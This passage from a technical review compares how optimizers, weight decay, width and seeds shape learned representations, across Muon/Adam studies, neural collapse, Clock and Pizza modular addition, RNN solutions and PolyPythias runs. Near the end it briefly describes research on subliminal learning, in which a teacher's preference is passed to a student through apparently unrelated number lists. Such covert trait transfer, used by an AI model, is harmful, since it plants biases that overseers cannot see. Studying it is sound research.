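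Their main measure of the hidden layers is effective rank. If a matrix of activations has singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, then

effective rank = exp(−Σ qᵢ log qᵢ), where qᵢ = σᵢ² / Σⱼ σⱼ²

Each qᵢ is the share of the layer's squared activity that lies along direction i. Two directions with equal shares give an effective rank of 2, while shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give 1.38. Networks A and B from the toy comparison of similarity measures have these effective ranks even though they carry the same information, so a difference in effective rank does not show that two networks have different features.

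Averaged over layers, the 124M language model had an effective rank of 16.0 with Muon and 11.1 with Adam. In the larger one, the gap was only 29.7 to 28.3, which could easily be noise given a single run of each. The results for ViT-S were clearer:

| ViT-S trained with | Mean effective rank | Final-layer margin | Accuracy on corrupted ImageNet | Accuracy on Food-101 | Accuracy on Stanford Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
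| SGD | 3.39 | 2.74 | 49.2% | 69.2% | 40.4% |
| Adam | 1.86 | 3.13 | 54.1% | 71.6% | 44.8% |
| Muon | 6.88 | 3.29 | 55.8% | 71.9% | 46.4% |

"Adam" here means AdamW. The margin is the logit for the correct class minus the highest logit for any other class, so the larger the margin, the bigger the disturbance needed to change the answer. For the last two columns, Ruan and colleagues froze each network and trained a new linear classifier on its last hidden layer to recognize dishes or car models.

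Muon was best on average in all of these tests, but not always by much. On Stanford Cars, the gap between Muon and Adam was smaller than the standard deviation of Adam's three runs. With ResNet-18, Muon beat SGD by only 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points on the four new classification tasks, although it beat Adam by up to 3.7. On text with typing errors, the 124M language model had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 37.9 when trained with Muon and 39.7 when trained with Adam.

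Effective rank also doesn't reliably predict transfer, since the number of directions a network uses doesn't show what it uses them for. ViT-S had a higher average effective rank when trained with SGD than with Adam, but did worse on three of the four new tasks. In the counting and routing experiments of Dragutinović and colleagues, spreading activity or weights over more directions went with memorization, whereas for Ruan and colleagues it went with better transfer.

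A larger problem is that Ruan and colleagues compared networks after equal amounts of training, not at equal loss. Muon trains faster, so some of its advantage may come from having learned more of the same features by the end. The accuracy comparison on new classes is reasonable evidence that the last layers differ in some way, but Ruan and colleagues did not match individual features or calculate similarity scores between networks.

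### Equal loss in a simplified model

Ruan and colleagues address the question of equal loss theoretically, by analyzing a linear classifier whose classes come in groups, such as breeds within the group "dogs". Each input has a part of strength a that identifies its group and a part of strength b that identifies its exact class, where a is no larger than b. Each group has n classes.

Every optimizer in this model learns both distinctions. The only difference is the ratio ρ between how strongly the outputs separate groups and how strongly they separate classes within a group:

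Muon: ρ = √(1 + a²n/b²)  Adam: ρ = 1 + an/b

With a = b and 100 classes per group, ρ is about 10 for Muon and 101 for Adam. Adam therefore emphasizes the difference between dogs and other animals, relative to the difference between two breeds, much more than Muon does. Ruan and colleagues prove that when there are many groups and classes, Muon has a larger average margin and a higher effective rank than Adam at any given loss. Muon also beats gradient descent, except when the loss becomes extremely small.

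In this model, the optimizer changes only the strengths of the features. Stretching one distinction and shrinking the other turns the outputs under Adam into those under Muon, so the two sets are linearly equivalent. CCA would give them a perfect score, but CKA would not. This fits the result with the digit and the pixel. However, the model assumes that the features already exist in the input, so it cannot show whether a network would learn a feature with one optimizer but not with another.

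### Networks with equal error but different predictions

Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues' *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) has the best control for seeds among these studies. They trained networks to forecast the next day's volatility (the size of price movements) for S&P 500 stocks from the previous 100 days. They combined four architectures with SGD, Adam and Muon, tuned the learning rate and weight decay for each combination, and trained each 13 times. Most combinations had statistically indistinguishable errors on 564,795 held-out observations.

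They measured the distance between two networks as the root mean square difference between their predictions. They then divided the average distance between runs with different optimizers by the average distance between runs with the same one:

R = C / ((W₁ + W₂) / 2)

where C is the distance between the two groups, and W₁ and W₂ are the distances within each group. For the simplest architecture, a multilayer perceptron, C was 0.0539 for Adam and Muon, and the distances within the groups were 0.0400 and 0.0119, so R was 2.08. R was 1.38 for the convolutional network, 1.39 for a recurrent network called an LSTM, and 1.13 for the transformer. A ratio of 1 would mean that switching optimizers made no more difference than changing the seed.

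The average in the denominator can be misleading if one optimizer is unusually consistent, as Muon was in the perceptron. Dividing by the larger of the two distances instead gave ratios of 1.35, 1.22 and 1.33 for the first three architectures, all significantly above 1. The transformer's ratio of 1.08 was not significantly above 1.

Cortesi and colleagues also trained 36 networks with starting weights and data order matched across optimizers. In 11 of 12 comparisons, switching the optimizer changed the predictions 1.3 to 7.8 times as much as repeating the training with the same optimizer. The exception was again Adam and Muon in the transformer. In these matched runs, the predictions differed by 5% to 17% of the typical forecast error, even though the sizes of the errors differed by less than 0.7% of that error.

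The LSTM also relied more on a band of intermediate days in the price history when trained with Muon, and more on recent days when trained with Adam. Cortesi and colleagues estimated this by attributing each forecast to the 100 inputs and taking the median over 13 runs, so the pattern probably isn't an accident of one seed. However, they didn't compare hidden layers, and a network might encode the intermediate days even if they have little effect on its forecasts.

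One would also expect the optimizer to matter a lot in volatility forecasting. The data are very noisy, and a simple linear model had a lower error than any of the neural networks. Many different functions fit about equally well, so the training method has more influence over which one a network learns. On a task with less noise, fewer functions might fit the data well.

The learning rate is probably responsible for part of the difference between optimizers. When Cortesi and colleagues continued training the SGD perceptron with a learning rate ten times smaller, the curvature of the loss around its weights rose from about 29 to 85, and the loss kept falling. The original step size had kept the network out of a more sharply curved region. Comparing tuned optimizers therefore means comparing the optimizers together with their learning rates and other settings.

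### Comparing hidden layers during training

Sharon and Dar (2024), in *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?*, used CKA mostly to compare each hidden layer with itself at different times in training. They trained ResNet-18 and a vision transformer for up to 4,000 passes through the data, long after the networks had fitted almost all the training images. With SGD, the layers changed in fairly distinct phases as the networks first learned general patterns and then memorized unusual images, while with Adam they changed more gradually.

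They also found that, late in training with Adam, the first layer of ResNet-18 became more similar to a random, untrained layer than to the same layer at the point where test error had been lowest. This did not happen with SGD, or with Adam when they raised ε from 10⁻⁸ to 0.01, which largely turns off the rescaling of individual weights. The rescaling therefore seems necessary for the effect but not sufficient, since narrower networks did not show it even with the usual ε.

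The first layer had high CKA with its random starting state throughout training, so this does not necessarily mean that Adam erased the layer's features. A second measure, based on the decisions of linear classifiers trained on the layer, showed larger changes and suggested that the return toward randomness was temporary.

Sharon and Dar compared Adam and SGD directly in an appendix, but found it difficult to draw conclusions from the result. The comparison also lacks a baseline from repeated runs of each optimizer. The study is good evidence that the choice of optimizer changes the course of training, but it doesn't settle whether it leads to different features.

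### Weight decay and neural collapse

Neural collapse is a pattern that can appear in the last hidden layer when a classifier keeps training after it has fitted its training images. The layer's activations for images of the same class move toward a single point, and the points for different classes spread out until every pair is equally far apart. The output weights for each class also line up with that class's point.

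Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer Choice Matters for the Emergence of Neural Collapse*, trained small image classifiers with six optimizers, three learning rates, six momentum values and six weight decay values, for a planned 3,888 runs. Stronger weight decay led to more neural collapse, up to the point where it prevented training. Networks trained with Adam collapsed, but those trained with AdamW did not, even with much stronger weight decay.

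Adam and AdamW differ only in how they apply weight decay. Adam uses coupled weight decay, adding λW to the gradient before averaging and rescaling it. AdamW shrinks the weights in a separate step. Zhao and colleagues mixed the two methods while keeping the total decay fixed. As the coupled share increased, the measures of collapse improved smoothly, but validation accuracy stayed about the same.

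Their explanation involves the sum of the output weights over all classes, which must approach zero for a full collapse. With ten classes, the gradient for one class's feature might be −0.9 for the correct class and 0.1 for each of the other nine, which adds up to zero. SGD's gradient updates therefore don't change the sum, and weight decay gradually shrinks it toward zero.

In a simplified version of Adam that keeps only the sign of each entry, the gradient becomes −1 and nine values of +1, which add up to 8, so each step now pushes the sum away from zero. With separate weight decay, as in AdamW, the push and the shrinkage balance when the sum reaches size 8/λ. With coupled weight decay, λW eventually grows large enough to reverse some of the signs, and Zhao and colleagues prove that the sum can return to zero if the learning rate declines appropriately.

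This theorem is about the output weights, not the features. It assumes the features have already collapsed and stay fixed. The sum it tracks also has no effect on the network's answers, because adding the same vector to every class's output weights leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Experiments give mixed results on whether features collapse less with AdamW than with Adam. In one comparison on pictures of clothing, the spread within classes was 0.20 for AdamW and 0.04 for Adam, where lower values mean more collapse. But among the runs with the best-aligned output weights for each optimizer, the spread was 0.01 for AdamW and 0.04 for Adam. AdamW's class points were also closer to equally spaced. With AdamW, the features and the output weights consistently failed to align. So the choice between Adam and AdamW clearly affects the output layer, but its effect on the hidden features seems to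 depend on the other hyperparameters.

Momentum had an effect too. Two SGD runs with the same weight decay and momentum values of 0.7 and 0.9 reached almost exactly the same training loss, but one had collapsed much further. Each combination of hyperparameters seems to have been run only once, so differences between individual runs could partly reflect the seed. The broad trends are more reliable because they hold across many combinations.

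If two runs reach complete neural collapse, each run maps all training pictures of the same class to one point, and the points for different classes are all equally far apart. CKA between the runs on those pictures would then be 1, even if the runs used different hyperparameters. Strong coupled weight decay might therefore make runs more alike partly by removing the differences between pictures of the same class.

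### How weight decay changes the number of features

Weight decay can also determine how many features a layer represents. A layer can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, which is called superposition. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) used weight decay to control superposition in a toy model. With little weight decay, the model represented many overlapping features, and with strong weight decay it represented only a few.

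To see why, suppose a layer has one unit and must store two features. Each feature is either 0 or 1, and they are never active together. The unit's activity is h = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the network reconstructs feature i as ReLU(wᵢh). If w₁ and w₂ have opposite signs, activity from one feature produces a negative value for the other, which the ReLU replaces with zero. Both features can therefore share the unit without interfering.

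If feature i is active with probability pᵢ, the average squared error plus the weight decay penalty is

p₁(1 − w₁²)² + p₂(1 − w₂²)² + λ(w₁² + w₂²)

This is smallest when wᵢ² = 1 − λ/(2pᵢ) if λ is less than 2pᵢ, and when wᵢ = 0 otherwise. The table shows the results for one feature active 10% of the time and one active 2% of the time.

| Weight decay λ | Strength w² of the common feature | Strength w² of the rare feature |
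|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 0.03 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 0.75 | 0 |

With weight decay between 0 and 0.03, the networks have the same two features at different strengths. At 0.05, the rare feature is gone, and no linear map could recover it. Changing weight decay can therefore alter a feature's strength or remove the feature, depending on the size of the change and how common the feature is. In the linear autoencoder, by contrast, moderate weight decay made weaker components fainter, but the best solutions still kept them.

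Real features often occur together, which changes the result. Suppose a layer has two units and two features. The features are active together 10% of the time, and exactly one of them is active 1% of the time. The network has the same form as before, except that each feature has a direction instead of a single weight. Without weight decay, the best solution puts the two directions at right angles. The angle falls to about 84 degrees at λ = 0.002 and about 65 degrees at λ = 0.006, and the directions are identical at λ = 0.01.

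This happens because each feature now helps to reconstruct the other whenever both are active, so smaller weights are enough. The error is larger when only one is active, but that is rare. Once the directions are identical, the layer still records how many of the two features are active, but not which one when only one is. A study that looked for each feature separately might match both to the same direction and miss this loss of information.

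These calculations assume that training reaches the best solution and that weight decay acts as a simple penalty on the loss. AdamW instead shrinks the weights in a separate step, and its rescaling of gradients might help it keep rare features that the penalty would remove. The exact thresholds therefore shouldn't carry over to a language model, but common features seem likely to survive changes in weight decay better than rare ones. If so, strong weight decay could make the runs that use it more similar to each other without making them more similar to runs with weak weight decay.

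## Small networks on tasks whose solutions can be read

Similarity measures can disagree about the same two networks, so a low score might reflect the choice of measure more than any difference in features. On a small enough task, researchers can avoid this problem by working out the algorithm each network uses, sometimes as an explicit formula, and comparing the algorithms. They can also test the networks on every possible input.

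The best-known example is modular addition, which wraps around the way hours do on a clock. Eight hours after 7 o'clock is 3 o'clock, so 7 + 8 = 3. Small transformers can learn this task perfectly, but hyperparameters affect which algorithm they learn.

### Two ways to add on a clock

The Clock algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues found in a small transformer, does modular addition by adding angles. For example, if the numbers 0 to 11 are spaced 30 degrees apart around a dial, 7 is at 210 degrees and 8 is at 240. The two angles add up to 450 degrees, or one full turn plus 90, and 90 degrees is the position of 3.

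*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a second algorithm, called Pizza, which averages the two points instead of adding their angles. The midpoint of 7 and 8 lies inside the circle, in the direction of 225 degrees. Doubling that angle gives 450 degrees, which is the same direction as 90 degrees, or 3 again.

The doubling is necessary because different pairs with the same sum can have midpoints on opposite sides of the center. For example, 1 + 2 is also 3, but the midpoint of 1 and 2 is at 45 degrees. Doubling 45 gives 90, so the answer is still 3. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 3 lie on one line through the center, and the area around that line forms two opposite slices of the pizza.

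A weakness of the Pizza algorithm is that the midpoint moves toward the center as the two numbers get further apart on the dial.

| Numbers | Angle between them | Midpoint's distance from the center | Midpoint's direction, doubled | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 8 | 30° | 0.97 | 90° | 3 |
| 11 and 3 | 120° | 0.50 | 60° | 2 |
| 2 and 7 | 150° | 0.26 | 270° | 9 |
| 3 and 9 | 180° | 0 | none | can't tell |

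The pairs 3 and 9, 2 and 8, and 1 and 7 all have their midpoint at the center, although their sums differ.

This weakness leaves a trace in the network's outputs. Suppose the numbers run from 0 to p − 1 and the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p and k is a whole number called the frequency. The logits for a possible answer c are then

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

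The shared factor equals 1 for the correct answer, so an ideal Clock network gives that answer the same logit for every pair, while a Pizza network gives it a smaller logit when the two numbers are nearly opposite.

Networks can compensate by using several circles with different frequencies. With k = 5, each number on the 12-hour dial sits 150 degrees after the previous one. The numbers 2 and 7 are nearly opposite on the ordinary dial but only 30 degrees apart on this one, so adding the logits from both circles gives a clear answer. Exact opposites such as 3 and 9 remain opposite, but no two numbers are exactly opposite when p is odd, and Zhong and colleagues used p = 59. When they kept only one circle of a Pizza network's input representation, the network's accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4%, while a Clock network got every answer right.

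The two algorithms also need different operations. Adding angles requires multiplication, because cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y. A transformer's attention can multiply activations. The Pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is approximately cos 2t. Two ReLU units can compute an absolute value, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

### Attention and width affect the choice

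Zhong and colleagues varied a hyperparameter they call the attention rate to find out what determines the algorithm. At a rate of 1, the transformer has ordinary attention. At 0, a constant pattern replaces the learned one, so the attention layer can only add its inputs together. Rates in between mix the two patterns.

Zhong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers with a width of 128 and attention rates between 0 and 1. In a second set, they also varied the width from 32 to 512. A third set had two to four layers. They trained each network on 80% of the 3,481 possible pairs and discarded the minority that didn't reach 100% accuracy on the remaining 20%.

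They classified the networks automatically with two measures:

- Distance irrelevance is the average standard deviation of the correct answer's logit among pairs that are equally far apart, divided by its standard deviation over all pairs. It is usually below 0.4 for Pizza networks, because the distance between the numbers largely determines the logit, and above 0.4 for Clock networks.
- Gradient symmetricity measures whether a logit responds in the same way to small changes in either input's representation. It is close to 1 for Pizza networks, which start by adding the two representations. In an ideal Clock network with one circle, it is the cosine of the angle between the two numbers, which averages to 0 over all pairs.

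A typical Pizza network scored 0.17 and 0.99 on these measures, and a typical Clock network scored 0.85 and 0.33.

The one-layer networks with circular representations mostly learned the Pizza algorithm at low attention rates and the Clock algorithm at high ones. At a width of 128, the transition was fairly sharp. It came at a higher attention rate in wider networks, so widening a network without changing its attention rate could switch it from Clock to Pizza. Zhong and colleagues suggest that this happens because extra width makes the linear layers more capable, while each attention weight is still a single number. After several tries, they found a Pizza network with ordinary attention at a width of 1,024.

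This is good evidence that hyperparameters can change the algorithm a network learns from the same data, even when accuracy is perfect with both algorithms. But the attention rate is an artificial hyperparameter that practitioners don't normally adjust. The learning rate was always 0.001 and the weight decay always 2, so the experiments don't show whether either affects which algorithm a network learns. Training time might matter, since one Clock network had a Pizza-like pattern early in training that gradually disappeared.

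The two algorithms also describe only a minority of the networks. 34% of the one-layer networks and between 6% and 12% of the deeper ones passed Zhong and colleagues' fairly strict test for circular representations. Some of the others represented the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out how these networks add.

### One abstract algorithm

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that, at a more abstract level, Clock and Pizza networks use the same algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

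The exact theorem lets one add numbers using only their remainders. On the 12-hour dial, 7 and 8 leave remainders of 1 and 2 when divided by 3, so their sum must leave 0, which narrows the answer to 0, 3, 6 or 9. When divided by 4, they leave 3 and 0, so their sum must leave 3, which narrows the answer to 3, 7 or 11. The answer is 3, the only number that meets both conditions.

A prime number such as 59 can't be split this way, but a network can do something similar with circles. McCracken and colleagues found that the input to a typical first-layer neuron follows a sine wave with a single frequency. The neuron is active for a group of possible answers that lie close together on the circle for that frequency. Numbers that are close together at one frequency are usually far apart at another, so a few frequencies are enough to identify the right answer.

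In an idealized version with m frequencies, the logit for answer c is

cos(w₁(a + b − c)) + … + cos(wₘ(a + b − c))

The correct answer always gets a logit of m, because every term equals 1. A wrong answer gets a logit close to m only if it lies near the correct one on nearly every circle. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of random frequencies needed to make this unlikely grows only with the logarithm of p. For p = 59, their formula gives a 90% chance that, with five random frequencies, the correct answer's logit is at least 0.5 higher than any other.

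They tested this account on transformers with attention rates of 0 and 1 and on networks without attention, with one to four layers and a range of hyperparameters. In many of these networks, they could replace the neurons' inputs with fitted sine waves without losing any accuracy. The number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of p, as predicted. For p = 66, which has some exact groups of remainders, the networks tended to use the frequencies that correspond to those groups.

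This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because McCracken and colleagues agree that the Clock and Pizza circuits can be very different. They compare the circuits to two programs that search a graph in the same order but store their data differently. The disagreement is mostly about which level of description to call the "algorithm".

| Level of description | Clock and Pizza networks with the same frequencies | Two Clock networks with different frequencies |
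|---|---|---|
| Answers | same | same |
| Combining several circles to single out the answer | same | same |
| How each circle combines the two numbers | different | same |
| Which numbers are neighbors on the circles | same | different |

Standard similarity measures such as canonical correlation analysis (CCA) would be misleading in these cases. In an idealized version, the input representations of the Clock and Pizza networks are linearly equivalent, so their canonical correlations are all 1, and CCA would rate the networks as identical even though they use different algorithms. The two Clock networks use the same algorithm, but CCA would rate them as completely different. Their canonical correlations are 0 because sine waves with different whole-number frequencies are uncorrelated over the 59 numbers. Comparing a later layer might help with the Clock and Pizza networks, but not with the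 two Clock networks.

Researchers can use the abstract account to decide what to look for in a new network, and it might cover some of the networks that Zhong and colleagues set aside. They tested the main directions of the input representation, and a direction that mixes two frequencies would fail their test even if every neuron followed a single sine wave. However, the abstract account doesn't predict which frequencies a particular network will learn, or whether the network will be less confident about numbers on opposite sides of a circle. Someone who wanted to edit the network or predict its mistakes would still need the lower-level details.

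Some architectural choices also change how many features a network learns. Networks with one hidden layer and no trainable input representation learn every possible frequency (29 for p = 59). McCracken and colleagues found that adding a trainable input representation or another hidden layer reduced this to a handful, but they don't know why.

### Different solutions with the same hyperparameters

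Recurrent neural networks (RNNs) provide a broader set of examples. An RNN reads its input one step at a time and updates its internal state with a rule such as

hₜ = tanh(W hₜ₋₁ + U xₜ + b)

where hₜ is the state at step t, xₜ is the input, and W, U and b are learned. Researchers can often tell how an RNN solves a task by following its state over time. For example, the state might settle at a fixed point, where it stops changing, or go around a repeating loop called a limit cycle.

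In *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021) began with a network of two neurons that started in the state (1, 0) and had to be at (0, 1) at time 10. They trained 10,000 copies from random starting weights and found several kinds of solution. Some copies settled near the target, some went around a limit cycle that passed near it, and others passed through it and then decayed to zero. The loss depended only on the state at time 10, so it didn't favor any of these solutions over the others.

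They then trained 400 networks of 20 to 50 units on each of three harder tasks. In delayed discrimination, the network receives two pulses separated by a delay and must indicate which was stronger. One network stored the first pulse using approximate fixed points, while another with identical hyperparameters used limit cycles. Both did well on the training data, but the second network's output began to oscillate with stronger pulses and longer delays.

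In interval reproduction, the network receives two pulses and has to produce a third after a wait equal to the one between them. One solution was to measure both waits with the same sequence of states. If the second pulse came later than it ever had in training, a network with this solution produced its output before the second pulse arrived. Turner and colleagues reduced each network's behavior to a small graph and found that most networks on this task belonged to one of four types. Different seeds can therefore lead to qualitatively different solutions, but the variety is limited.

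Networks agree much more on other tasks. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, trained RNNs to add up one of two noisy signals, with a cue indicating which one. They used ten seeds at each of four scales of starting weights, from 0.01 to 1.5. All 40 networks found the same solution, in which the running total moves along one line of fixed points for each cue. A linear map could predict any network's activity from any other's almost perfectly. The starting scale did have a small effect, as the networks clustered somewhat by scale in a comparison of their dynamics.

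Qian and Pehlevan found other solutions by penalizing new networks when a linear map could predict an earlier network's activity from theirs. The new networks still solved the task, but they kept the running total in oscillating activity instead of along a line. Ordinary training never produced such solutions.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) ran the study closest to a direct test of hyperparameters. According to Turner and colleagues, Maheswaranathan's group trained thousands of RNNs on a few standard tasks while systematically varying the hyperparameters. The geometry of the activity differed considerably between architectures, but the underlying dynamics were mostly the same. Turner and colleagues think their own results differ partly because they chose other tasks and partly because they tested the networks on unexpected inputs. Networks trained on the same task are probably also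 alike in some ways and different in others. For example, *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports that one group of units remained largely independent in every run, while other parts of the internal structure varied.

### What makes recurrent networks agree

Solution degeneracy is the variety of solutions among runs that perform equally well. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) measured it in 3,400 RNNs, with 50 seeds for each setting. The four tasks were remembering binary signals, delayed discrimination, generating sine waves, and tracking a position from speed and direction. Training stopped shortly after each network reached a fixed loss for its task, so differences in performance probably don't explain the results.

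They compared the networks at three levels:

- For internal dynamics, they fitted a matrix A to each network that predicts how its activity changes from one step to the next. The distance between two networks is the minimum of ‖A₁ − C A₂ C⁻¹‖ over all rotations and reflections C.
- For weights, they used the minimum of ‖W₁ − PᵀW₂P‖ over all reorderings P of the units, so merely shuffling the units makes no difference.
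- For behavior outside the training range, they doubled the length of the trial, or of the delay in delayed discrimination, and measured the standard deviation of the loss across seeds.

The main hyperparameter was γ, which controls feature-learning strength, or how far training moves a network's features from their random start. The network's output is divided by γ, so with a large γ the internal activity has to change a lot to produce the right output. With a small γ, slight changes are enough, and the network can rely on its initial random features, which is called lazy learning. In a summary of the study, Huang and Rajan (2026) compare a lazy network to a student who plugs numbers into a memorized formula.

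| Change | Internal dynamics across seeds | Weights across seeds | Behavior on longer trials across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger feature learning | more alike | less alike | less alike |
| Greater width | more alike | more alike | more alike |
| Stronger regularization | more alike | more alike | more alike |
| Harder task | more alike | less alike | more alike |

The effect of feature learning on dynamics makes sense because lazy networks depend on random features that differ between seeds, whereas networks that learn their features all adapt to the same task. The weights of networks that learn features also move further from their different starting points, which could leave those weights further apart.

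But the results for weights partly reflect the size of the weights, because the weight distance grows when the weights grow, even if their pattern stays the same. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are 1.4 apart, and (3, 0) and (0, 3) are 4.2 apart, although the angle between them is 90 degrees in both cases. Regularization shrinks the weights, which by itself tends to reduce the distance. Rescaling every network's weights to the same size would show whether the results hold without this effect.

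The behavioral result has a similar problem. In three of the four tasks, networks with stronger feature learning varied more on longer trials, but they also had a higher average loss, which Huang and colleagues suggest may be due to overfitting. Larger losses leave more room for variation, so the greater variation may not mean that the networks make more varied kinds of mistakes. Still, the result shows that more similar dynamics during training don't guarantee more similar behavior elsewhere.

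It is also unclear whether stronger feature learning makes the features themselves more alike. When Huang and colleagues compared activations with SVCCA, the results didn't consistently follow the trends for dynamics. They argue that SVCCA is less suitable for RNNs because it ignores the order of the time steps. That is a good reason to prefer the measure of dynamics for studying how a network computes its answer, but SVCCA is arguably more relevant to whether two networks encode the same properties of the input.

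### Width without lazy learning

Wider image classifiers also tend to agree more with each other, perhaps only because they change less during training. Huang and colleagues tested this explanation in RNNs using maximal update parameterization, which rescales the starting weights and the learning rate to keep feature learning about equally strong at every width.

With γ held at 1, wider networks were still more alike at all three levels. The main comparison covered widths of 64, 128 and 256, and a more detailed comparison on the binary memory task covered widths from 32 to 512. Feature learning weakened slightly with width in one task, but weaker feature learning made dynamics less alike in the other experiments, so it can't explain why wider networks were more alike.

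With ordinary scaling, wider networks were usually more alike too, except on the binary memory task, where the widest networks became much lazier and their dynamics less alike. The effect of width can therefore depend on whether the other hyperparameters change with it. These experiments are the best evidence so far that width itself makes runs more consistent, but they used small RNNs, and the mechanism in image classifiers could be different.

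The effect of the learning rate is harder to isolate because Huang and colleagues multiplied the learning rate by γ whenever they changed γ. They also compared only networks with the same setting, so their results show that some settings produce more consistent dynamics than others, but not whether a network with strong feature learning has the same dynamics as a lazy one.

### Penalties that lead to different solutions

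Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, show how a single hyperparameter can move the best solution from one type to another. They studied a linear RNN that receives a number and has to output it after a delay τ. Among the networks that do this perfectly, they looked for the one with the lowest value of

total activity + λ · (sum of squared weights)

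where total activity is the squared size of the state, added up over time.

When λ is large, the best network stores the number along a single direction and holds it there throughout the delay. This needs only small weights, but the network stays active the whole time. When λ is small, the best network resembles a chain in which the signal starts weak and passes through many directions, growing at each step until it reaches the output at the right moment. This keeps activity low for most of the delay but requires large weights.

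An approximate calculation gives a best chain length proportional to λ^(−1/4) · τ^(3/4), so reducing λ by a factor of 16 doubles it. Numerical optimization also found solutions that used more directions as λ fell, though the chains had some feedback connections.

A similarity measure such as CKA could easily miss this difference. Most of the variance in the chain's activity comes from the last few steps, where the signal is strongest, so the activity appears to have only a few dimensions however long the chain is. CKA would give little weight to the early steps, even though a small disturbance there can have a large effect on the output because the later steps amplify it.

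Ordinary weight decay approximates a penalty on the sum of squared weights. But Qian and Pehlevan also show that, under certain assumptions, gradient descent from small starting weights finds the single-direction solution without a penalty. Weight decay would therefore favor a solution that training tends to find anyway, while a penalty on activity could lead the network to a different one.

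## Language models pretrained several times on the same text

Researchers can train thousands of small recurrent networks, but pretraining a language model to predict the next token over billions of tokens of text takes too much compute to repeat that often. *Anytime Training with Schedule-Free Spectral Optimization* (2026) reports that one run of a 772-million-parameter model takes 120,000 steps, which was too much compute to repeat every configuration with new seeds. It repeated only its comparison at 125 million parameters. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) cites two recent comparisons at 1 to 8 billion parameters that used a single run per method.

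Researchers usually run hyperparameter sweeps to find the lowest loss. For example, *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) maps the validation loss of models with 30 million and 370 million parameters over a grid of learning rates and weight decay values. Those models would be ideal for comparing features, but that requires examining their hidden layers, not just their losses. In the 125-million-parameter comparison, the standard deviation of the loss across seeds was at most 0.006 nats (the usual unit of loss) for every optimizer, but networks with equal loss can still differ internally.

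Most of the evidence therefore comes from studies that change only the seed. These provide the within-setting baseline.

### Fifty runs of Pythia

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, added 45 runs to the Pythia family of language models, with nine new seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Together with the original runs, this gives ten runs per size. All of them trained for 143,000 steps on the same 300-billion-token collection of text, and runs of the same size used the same hyperparameters. The seed determined the starting weights and the order of the data. It also affected which documents shared a training sequence, so the runs saw the same text cut up differently.

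Van der Wal and colleagues studied the representations by training linear classifiers on a weighted mixture of each model's layers. The seven tasks included identifying parts of speech, named entities and sentiment. The classifiers began to improve at around pretraining step 1,000, and on most tasks they were close to their final scores by step 10,000. The timing was consistent across seeds, which is good evidence that the same properties became linearly readable at about the same time in each run. It doesn't show that the runs used the same directions, or that the distances between inputs' representations matched across runs.

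The results were also similar across sizes. van der Wal and colleagues followed three quantities through training and correlated them between each pair of sizes:

| Quantity | What it measures | Average correlation between sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | how accurately the classifier recovers the property | 0.99 |
| Codelength ratio | how compactly the classifier can describe the labels | 0.98 |
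| Subspace angle | how far the classifier's directions turn between successive checkpoints | 0.94 |

The model sizes differ in width and depth, so this does compare hyperparameter settings. The comparison is fairly weak, though, because each correlation pools all seven tasks and will be high if the same tasks are easy for every model. The subspace angle fell to about 20 degrees by the end of training, but it is the angle between a run and its own earlier state, so it doesn't show how far apart runs with different seeds are.

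The models' answers agreed much less than one might expect from the classifier scores. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between runs with different seeds on two sets of science questions, using Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. κ was about 0.5 from step 10,000 onward. If each question has four options and both runs choose each option equally often, a κ of 0.5 means they give the same answer 62.5% of the time.

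In two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters, the loss spiked during training and the final accuracy was unusually low. To see when these runs diverged from the others, van der Wal and colleagues fitted a statistical model that assigned each checkpoint to one of five states, based on summaries of the weights such as their size and variance. The stable runs passed through the states in order, but the two unstable runs left this sequence long before their accuracy fell.

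A researcher who compared hyperparameters using one run per setting, and happened to use one of these seeds, would probably attribute the seed's effect to the hyperparameter.

### Starting weights and data order

The PolyPythias release also includes 160-million-parameter models meant to separate the effects of starting weights and data order. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) used them to study how much different kinds of text contribute to learning at each stage, and tentatively concluded that data order matters somewhat more than starting weights.

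*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found that the released models with supposedly different starting weights didn't use different initialization seeds. Comparing these models would therefore make starting weights seem unimportant, whatever their real effect. The flaw doesn't affect the main PolyPythias results, because those runs varied starting weights and data order together.

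Tang and colleagues trained two replacement models with different starting weights, then tested how easily a preference passes from one model to another through apparently unrelated data. They fine-tuned a teacher to favor an animal, had it generate lists of numbers, and trained a student on those lists. The table shows how often the student favored the animal more than every control student did. For the students that did so, it also shows the median increase over a matched control.

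| Teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
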